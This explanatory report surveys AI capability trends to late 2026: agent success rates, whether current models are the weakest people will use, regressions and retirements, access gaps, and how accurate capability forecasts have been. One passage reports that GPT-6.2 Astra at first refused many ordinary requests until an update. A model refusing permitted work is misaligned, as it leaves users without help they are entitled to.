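Delegating therefore saves time only if c is less than pT. For a three-hour task, the limit on writing and checking time is 41 minutes at OpenAI's March success rate of 23% and 83 minutes at October's 46%. A researcher who spent an hour on these steps would have lost an average of 19 minutes per task in March and saved 23 in October. The formula assumes that the researcher always spots a failure and that a failed attempt is worthless. Undetected mistakes would reduce the savings, while partly useful failed attempts would increase them.

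OpenAI's researchers think that agents help. In October, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024. In another survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. But OpenAI's staff don't pay these prices and have reasons to think well of their employer's product, so this is weaker evidence than a trial that times people's work.

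People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, the project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though according to The Decoder, many weren't very original.

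If AI makes researchers more productive, discoveries should eventually come faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that they had in mathematics and in the search for software security flaws. It found no clear change in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including work on the chess program Stockfish, file compression and the NanoGPT speedrun. Progress in these efforts is also easy to check automatically, so ease of checking alone can't explain where discovery has sped up. The cost of running experiments may also limit the pace of discovery.

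## Are today's AI systems the weakest that people will ever use?

The success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. Anyone who planned the rest of the year around the agents' performance in March would have planned badly. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use new technology, has a well-known rule for avoiding this mistake. He wrote in a 2024 book that whatever AI people are using now "is going to be the worst AI you will ever use." Lynch Insights includes the sentence in *Co-Intelligence*, a page of quotations from the book.

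Mollick meant this as advice on planning, and the version he gave to Stanford Seed (2024), a programme for entrepreneurs, begins with the word "assume". He thought too many startups were building products around the problems of current models, such as software that looks up documents and adds them to a model's prompt. Such a company could lose its market if later models no longer need the help. Big Think, in an article on Mollick's rules, adds that any task AI has failed at is worth revisiting.

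Advice like this can be good even if it isn't certain to be right. If a startup needs two years to build a product that works around a flaw, and there is a 70% chance that new models will lack the flaw by then, the product is probably a bad bet. In *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick (2024) himself expected progress to slow. One of the book's four scenarios had AI not improving any further, though Knowledge at Wharton reports that he thought this unlikely.

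People who say that today's AI systems are the weakest anyone will ever use often mean something stronger. They could mean that the best available system never gets worse, that each new model beats the last at everything, that the product a particular person uses never gets worse, or that improvement will continue indefinitely.

### The best available system

Let s(m, k) be the score of model m on task k. The best result someone can get on that task is the highest score among the models they can use:

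best(k) = max s(m, k)

If every old model stays available, unchanged and at the same price, the best available system cannot get worse, even if every new model is worse than the old ones. A new model only adds a score to the existing ones, which cannot lower the highest score.

It stops being true by definition when a developer retires a model. The scores below are invented.

| | Editing a story | Fixing code |
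|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 50% |
| New model | 70% | 90% |
| Best result with both available | 80% | 90% |
| Best result after the old model's retirement | 70% | 90% |

The new model averages 80% and the old one 65%, so the developer has good reason to prefer the new one. But once the old model is retired, a person who only edits stories is left with a model that scores 10 points lower on that task. A chart of the best score so far would not show this loss, because the old model's score stays on the chart after the model is no longer available.

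Mollick writes in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (One Useful Thing, October 2026) that his sentence has been "literally true at every moment since" the book. He counts twenty models that have held the lead since GPT-4, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. This count is good evidence that the frontier kept advancing, but it doesn't show whether the leading model was ever unavailable.

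At least once, the best model open to the public was probably weaker than the best one available before. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but users then lost access to it. thezvi reports in *AI #175* that it returned after a few weeks, and that the episode set a precedent for ordering a model's withdrawal with 90 minutes' notice. The loss was small on the ECI, where GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind and both scores were uncertain by several points. It may have been larger for long jobs, since thezvi also notes that Fable had sharply raised scores on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects.

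### Newer models can be worse at some tasks

To beat its predecessor at everything, a new model has to improve on many skills. If it had a 95% chance of improving on each of 100 unrelated skills, its chance of improving on all of them would be 0.6%. Real skills tend to improve together, so the true chance is higher, but a few losses are still likely.

In an early and much-discussed paper, *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. One task was to decide whether a number was prime, and another was to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

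Chen and colleagues asked each question with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and task | March, no instruction | June, no instruction | March, step by step | June, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes | 59.6% | 51.0% | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | 27.0% | 32.0% | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, primes | 50.5% | 60.4% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
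| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | 32.2% | 27.6% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

GPT-4's scores fell sharply only when it was told to reason step by step. The June version mostly ignored that instruction, and its average answer on primes shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without the instruction, it did 9 points worse than the March version on primes and 5 points better on happy numbers. GPT-3.5 improved greatly on both tasks when told to reason, so one update seems to have stopped GPT-4 from usually following the instruction, while another made GPT-3.5 follow it more.

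*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study's first version, argues that this was a change in behaviour and not a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, while its behaviour is what it does under a particular one. The study's first version tested only prime numbers. The reply added 500 non-primes and found that GPT-4 had nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June. It argues that neither version of GPT-4 was really checking whether the numbers were prime.

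The 84.0% in the table comes from the revised study, in which half the numbers are not prime. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a rule that calls a number prime unless it ends in 5 or an even digit would score about 84% on such a test. The reply excluded numbers with small factors to prevent this shortcut. The happy-number results are better evidence that the March version did some real calculation, because its accuracy tripled when it wrote out the steps.

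The reply also explains how such changes happen. Developers give a model most of its abilities in one long, expensive round of training, then adjust its behaviour with cheaper, more frequent training that can bring out or suppress an ability. This was a fair summary in 2023, but developers now also use reinforcement learning to add abilities after the first round, so a later update could plausibly remove some too.

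For users, the difference between capability and behaviour may not matter much. The June version of GPT-4 more often added ordinary text around the code it wrote. The study counted such output as a failure because a computer could not run it directly. According to the reply, the study's first version did not check whether the code itself was right. A person could delete the extra text, but if a company's software passed GPT-4's answers straight to another program, its product might have suddenly stopped working.

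GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, but thezvi quotes a very negative review of it from Every, a company whose 30 staff try new models on their own work. They called Astra "a real step back for writing" and found that it stopped too soon when building complete programs. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

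Other users disagree, even about writing. Another post by thezvi quotes the writer Kelsey Piper, who had models predict scenes from an obscure detective novel and judged Astra the "runaway winner" at the writing itself. But Piper preferred Google's Gemini Neon for running experiments and analysing the results. Several people reported that Astra had solved hard mathematical problems that Claude Opus 5.5 could not.

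These opinions come from people who chose to post, so they can't show how common either experience is. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work support the complaints a little more. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better on them than GPT-6 Astra had a month earlier, though the tasks may have changed between the two rounds. No controlled test here compares the two models' writing, so Every's claim of a regression is plausible but unproven.

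Long-form writing has generally improved slowly. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (One Useful Thing, June 2026), Mollick says he wrote every chapter draft of his new book himself, partly because AI has trouble telling good stories. A novelist may therefore have little reason to upgrade to a new model, even if it scores many points higher on an index.

### The same product can get worse

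A product can also get worse while the model behind it stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most likely next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results and could exclude the best choice. Anthropic's status page listed 56.5 hours of disruption to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and almost a month of disruption to some Sonnet 4 requests, according to Willison (2025),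 a software developer who blogs about AI.

Some people were affected much more than these shares suggest. During the first fault, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too.

Anthropic admits that its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a misrouted request was 10 percentage points less likely to succeed (an invented figure), the fault would have lowered the average score by roughly 0.08 points in early August and 1.6 points in the worst hour. A single run of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2 to 3.5 points, so it would probably not have detected either drop.

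Users often suspect that companies make models worse on purpose to save money. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, and blames these problems entirely on the faults. But the users who complained had correctly noticed a change several weeks before the company could explain it.

Developers can also change which model answers under a given name. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Mollick complained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within a single conversation. Willison (2025), who quotes the complaint, adds that GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index at high reasoning effort but below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. Someone who moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 could have got worse answers to some questions even though the best available system had improved.

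Updating a model without changing its name can affect its behaviour as well as its accuracy. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Some of these changes are improvements. One user quoted by thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra refused many requests at first but became useful after a small update.

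Anyone who builds on these products therefore has reason to retest what already works, as well as what used to fail. Chen and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, which a company can do by regularly running a fixed set of its own tasks, several times each. Repeated runs matter because the same version of a model can answer the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that this happened at rates of 2.8% and 7.0% in Chen and colleagues' study. By comparison, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed between March and June, far more than chance could explain.

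### Capability that users cannot reach

The best AI available to the public is now further behind the best AI in existence than it was in June 2024, when the two were nearly the same. That month, Mollick told Stanford Seed that companies "do not have secretly better models", and that any child in Mozambique could use better AI than Goldman Sachs was using internally.

An AI model can exist before the public can use it, as the history of Claude Mythos shows. In April 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #162* that a leak had revealed the model while Anthropic was still keeping it internal. Later that month, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and withheld it from everyone else because of its hacking ability. The public got a model of the same class in June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.

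That launch still did not give everyone the same capability. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. How much this matters to users depends on how often it happens. In the test of professional work that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra, a fallback model took over from Claude Fable 5.2 on nine of 122 tasks, about 7%. A person whose work often triggers the safeguards, such as a security researcher, could find a new model less useful than an older one with looser safeguards.

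Some models may never reach the public. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies did this, AI could keep improving while the AI most people use stayed the same.

Governments can add delays too. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 was awaiting official clearance, according to thezvi. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes further legal limits, including outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That wait applies to research inside the company, so it would delay later models more than the release of a finished one.

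If public models trail internal ones by a fixed delay, they still improve along the same path, only later. The gap in capability equals the pace of progress multiplied by the delay. At the recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, a two-month delay leaves the public about 2.3 points behind. If the pace doubled, the gap would grow to 4.7 points, even as public models improved faster than before.

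Price also limits access. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that a $20 monthly subscription includes GPT-6.2 Astra. One user in thezvi's collection called it the smartest model they had ever worked with, but used up that plan's allowance so quickly that they kept Claude Opus 5.5 for routine coding. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, by contrast, would have cost $2,400 at customer prices.

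Unlike a delay, a retirement can leave users with a weaker system than the one they already had. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* notes that in 2023 OpenAI kept dated copies of its models available for only a few months and required software developers to update regularly. The practice remains controversial, and in November 2026 thezvi urged Anthropic not to retire Claude Opus 4.5, then a year old. Newer models score higher on the index, but retiring Opus 4.5 would put anyone with a task it does best in the same position as the story editor in the table above.

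### Downloadable models set a floor

Some developers publish a model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy and a suitable computer can run the model without the developer's help. The developer cannot retire that copy, redirect its requests to another model or change its behaviour with an update. The copy will perform equally well on the same tasks for as long as its owner can run it, so the best system available to that person during that time will be at least as capable as this model.

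If every commercial AI service closed tomorrow, people could still use models better than the best of early 2023. One Useful Thing counts 180 models that are better than GPT-4 was at its release. Many of them have downloadable weights, and nineteen can run on a modern smartphone.

An open model's weights stay the same after release, but the service running them can get worse. Most people use a large open model through a hosting company, and Epoch AI has found hosts that cut replies short or ignored the effort setting. A person can avoid this by running the model at home, but the largest models need expensive hardware, so someone with only a phone is guaranteed less capability.

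A fixed model also becomes less useful as the world changes. It answers old questions as well as ever, but its training data doesn't cover programming tools or laws that appeared later. Its owner can add some of this information to the prompt. Even so, the model's success rate on new work may fall while its score on a fixed benchmark stays the same.

### Will improvement continue indefinitely?

Mollick's sentence could be true even if AI improved only once more. If a better model came out next month and stayed available, people would from then on be using something stronger than today's best AI. In his 2026 book, quoted in Business Today's *ChatGPT made homework easier, but grades fell 17%*, he expects much stronger AI but accepts that a financial crash, a technical obstacle or government restrictions might slow progress. In Sana's interview *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation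 in the AI era*, he saw no particular reason to expect the growth in task length to continue, though he added that the AI companies saw no barrier and had been right so far.

Only a permanent stop would make the claim of indefinite improvement false, and a flat year is weak evidence of one because permanent and temporary stops look the same at first. The best ECI score rose by less than a point in the year after GPT-4's release, then rose faster than before, although an observer in early 2024 could reasonably have suspected a plateau.

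A longer plateau would be more convincing if it appeared at several developers at once, on tests that still had plenty of room for improvement. Evaluators would also need to see internal models, because public scores could go flat if companies stopped releasing their best work. If scores stopped rising while developers kept increasing their budgets, the methods would probably be reaching a limit, but a plateau that followed a collapse in budgets might last only until the money returned.

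Measured AI capability has not plateaued. The ECI has risen at a fairly steady rate since the first reasoning models, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored above the central projection for its release date. Further improvement over the next several months is therefore likely. The trend provides very little evidence about the 2030s, because the index covers only a few years, and training data, electricity, money or the law could limit progress more than they have so far.

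Results could also keep improving for some time after the last new model. Mollick told Big Think that even if work on the core models stopped, making them work better with tools and in industry would take another ten years. The ten years is a guess, but results can improve without any change to the model. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's custom setup added about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

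## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest on MATH, the set of competition problems that models had nearly mastered by late 2024. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to the score they had expected three years later.

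Most later forecasts of test scores have also been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including some of Todd's own for LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

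The table combines some of these predictions with others from this section. It includes forecasts from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |
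| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Respondents to a 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Todd, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters in Todd's comparison | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 h | passed in April 2026 |
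| Todd | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 h (about 5 to 9 h) | about 4 h in April 2026 |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 h (15 to 40 h) | about 16 h in April; an outside estimate of 30 to 40 h in November |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The median researcher's forecast was 28 years too late, and Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

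Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath don't explain why Todd's other inaccurate mathematics forecast was too low. Todd predicted a best score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, before the corrections.

Todd blames the forecast errors on two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read percentages too literally. If a model starts at 2% and its odds of success double at each step, its score is 4% after one step, 40% after five and 84% after eight. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 18% after eight steps.

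Ranking forecasters on this record requires some caution, because the questions cover a short period of unusually fast progress. Many of the questions would have resolved the same way for the same reason, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well even without skill.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The two SWE-bench forecasts were too high, although SWE-bench was one of the best-known programming tests. The test's faulty tasks may partly explain the error, since both forecasts were above the roughly 84% that a model could probably score legitimately.

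Anthropic made a bolder prediction, that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that it was imprecise and unlikely to come true. The date has not yet arrived, but Anthropic's staff told METR in autumn 2026 that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not replace them, which leaves very little time for the prediction to come true.

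Economic forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### A forecast withdrawn after seven weeks

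Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The record was then about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra predicted a higher figure because growth might have sped up.

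METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, each at least once, with ten months of the year left. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

Cotra's original forecast may turn out better than its replacement. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is above the original median but within the original range, and far below 100 hours. METR's tasks can't show which forecast was more accurate, because results above 16 hours are unreliable and, as METR (2026) explains, depend increasingly on how the analyst fits the curve. A forecast can therefore be judged right or wrong because of how someone else later fits the curve.

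A similar problem affects a prediction about how models perform when they answer without writing out any reasoning. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, measured time horizons under this restriction. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% interval from under one minute to about an hour. Researchers who later gave GPT-6 Astra the same tests estimated its horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. These estimates put Astra years ahead of the study's prediction.

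Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, so the usual curve fitted badly and gave a time horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of two to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of those tasks, and got a horizon of 19 minutes. One critic replied that nothing in the data shows Astra would fail every two-hour task. Among the 16 tests that each gave a usable horizon, the median was two to three minutes. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 is clearer than the size of that improvement in minutes, since Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 tests and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

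### AI 2027 against the record

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The two are compatible because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come later.

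*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how long changes took with how long the AI 2027 scenario had predicted they would take. For example, the scenario predicted that leading AI companies would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after it was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so progress on this measure ran at about a third of the predicted pace. Across all the measures, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a July update raised this figure to about 75%.

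At 65% of the forecast pace, the events set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

Individual results differed widely from the 65% average. The 80% time horizon grew slightly faster than the original model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. AI's contribution to the speed of research was much further behind. The blog Second Thoughts points out that it had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

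The scenario was much less accurate about real work. Its curve projected that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that the curve overstated by a factor of more than 100 the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the error in the curve, and some from METR's practice of timing people who are new to a task, a difference the forecasters had acknowledged. But agents at OpenAI still failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which is hard to reconcile with months of unaided work.

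### How the authors have revised their dates

The authors have moved their dates later and then earlier again. The milestones in the table differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the AI 2027 model |
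| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI researcher better than the best humans | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI researcher better than the best humans | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the December delay largely to assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed part of the delay. The November revision was mainly a response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario.

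The size of the speed-up surprised nearly everyone who had made a forecast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the group's models had implied a chance of under 4% that a speed-up that large would happen by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

When an event given a 4% chance seems to have happened, the model may be wrong, the forecaster may have been unlucky, or the measurement may be off. METR said it would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were only 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24x, which is within Greenblatt's range.

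Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several other trends, which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, such as METR's estimate, staff reports of their own productivity and the company's chart of how much research it has automated, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's redacted report "is missing too much", while Cotra wants far more concrete evidence to be public. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

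### The arithmetic of extrapolation

Many of these forecasts extend a line of steady doublings. The waiting time is

T = d × log₂(target ÷ current)

where d is the doubling time. Going from a 40-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, is a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. That takes 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, the rate on METR's older task suite since 2024, and 39 months at the long-run rate of seven months.

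The time needed to reach a 2,000-hour horizon depends less on the starting point than on the doubling time. If the true horizon today were 20 hours instead of 40, reaching the target would take one more doubling, which is 3.6 or seven months depending on the doubling time assumed. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven adds 19 months. The choice of measure can matter more than either, as the next table shows for the same target.

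| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 h, upper outside estimate, November 2026 | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| 4 h, METR's tasks at 80% success, April 2026 | 9.0 | late 2028 | mid-2031 |
| 2 h 13 min, OpenAI's own work at 50% success, October 2026 | 9.8 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| 16 min, OpenAI's own work at 80% success, October 2026 | 12.9 | mid-2030 | early 2034 |

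The last row is probably too optimistic because it uses growth rates from METR's tests. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates, the 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold between March and October, doubling about every 19 months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours around 2046. This growth rate is very weak evidence because it is based on two rough estimates seven months apart, but it shows how much two extrapolations of the same technology can differ.

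Even a slight bend in the trend line can shift a forecast by months. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, going from 40 to 2,000 hours takes 31 months, compared with 39 if every doubling takes seven months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, it takes 50 months.

The measured time horizon could grow faster if AI contributes to its own development, or because long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Cotra notes that several people can't usefully work together on one small bug, but they can split up a month-long project. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might be able to complete projects of almost any length, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this will work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

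AI capability on tasks that are easy to check may already be following a different trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier forecast that proved too low, which was that 50% time horizons on such software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's suite. It now estimates that the factor is about 20 and could be well over 100.

Progress could slow if spending stops growing so quickly. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Shortages of chips, electricity, training data or computing power for experiments could also slow progress. Companies or governments could choose to slow development, a possibility that Lifland and colleagues exclude from their forecast dates.

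### Why many experts still give distant dates

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute published the results in June, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

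These dates are consistent with fast benchmark growth because the question sets a much higher bar than any benchmark. The word "every" means that the date depends on the slowest occupation, even if AI passes the bar in most of the others decades earlier. Many occupations also involve open-ended work, on which progress is harder to measure and may be slower. Someone whose median is 2050 may also see a substantial chance that AI will pass the bar by 2032.

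The definition explains at most part of the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, a milestone at least roughly as demanding. They expect a superhuman AI researcher to improve AI so quickly that the remaining skills follow within a few years at most. Someone who expects AI to need separate data, testing and experience for each occupation would predict much later dates from the same benchmark scores.

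The institute's respondents also answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR's report on Anthropic, so a new poll might produce earlier dates. The researchers' 2054 forecast for mathematics is a good reason to distrust median forecasts of distant dates. But a single proof could settle the mathematics question, while the institute's question requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every occupation, including those where nobody has found a good way to measure success.

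## How do people outside the field form their expectations?

Professional forecasters can work from benchmark scores and trend lines, but most other people know AI from the products they use, the news and what AI companies tell them. In August 2026, Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff largely the same questions about AI's future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers. The table also includes some figures from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

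| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030 | 5% (workers only) | over half |
| Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
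| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into an economic model, so the figures are not respondents' own forecasts. US growth last year was 2.2%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, so if the model is right, even the public's answers imply a large change.

Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. About a quarter of each group thought it could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional. Nine in ten staff expected it to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Some of the disagreement was about whether AI would ever be able to do such work. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of US adults said it never would, compared with no more than 2% of staff.

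### How far to trust the survey

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level discovery. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way. Someone could therefore answer "by 2030" for the discovery and still doubt that AI would actually make one by then.

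The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults who had signed up for online surveys, and weighted the results to match the population by age, sex, education and other characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for every difference between people who join such panels and people who don't, and the survey missed adults who don't use the internet. Anthropic polled its own staff and got 1,334 responses, from every department.

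Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question. The 39% figure excludes these answers, and counting them would lower it to between 31% and 34%. Staff could not answer "don't know", though they could skip a question. This difference affects the comparison but is far too small to explain a gap of 52 points.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells AI and was about to offer shares to the public when it published the study. TecnoAndroid argues that the 91% measures how strongly staff share a belief, not how accurate the belief is. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, told reporters that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its staff's experience may show what is coming. Their experience could show how people will use AI at work, but it doesn't make them good judges of when AI will be capable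 of Nobel-level science.

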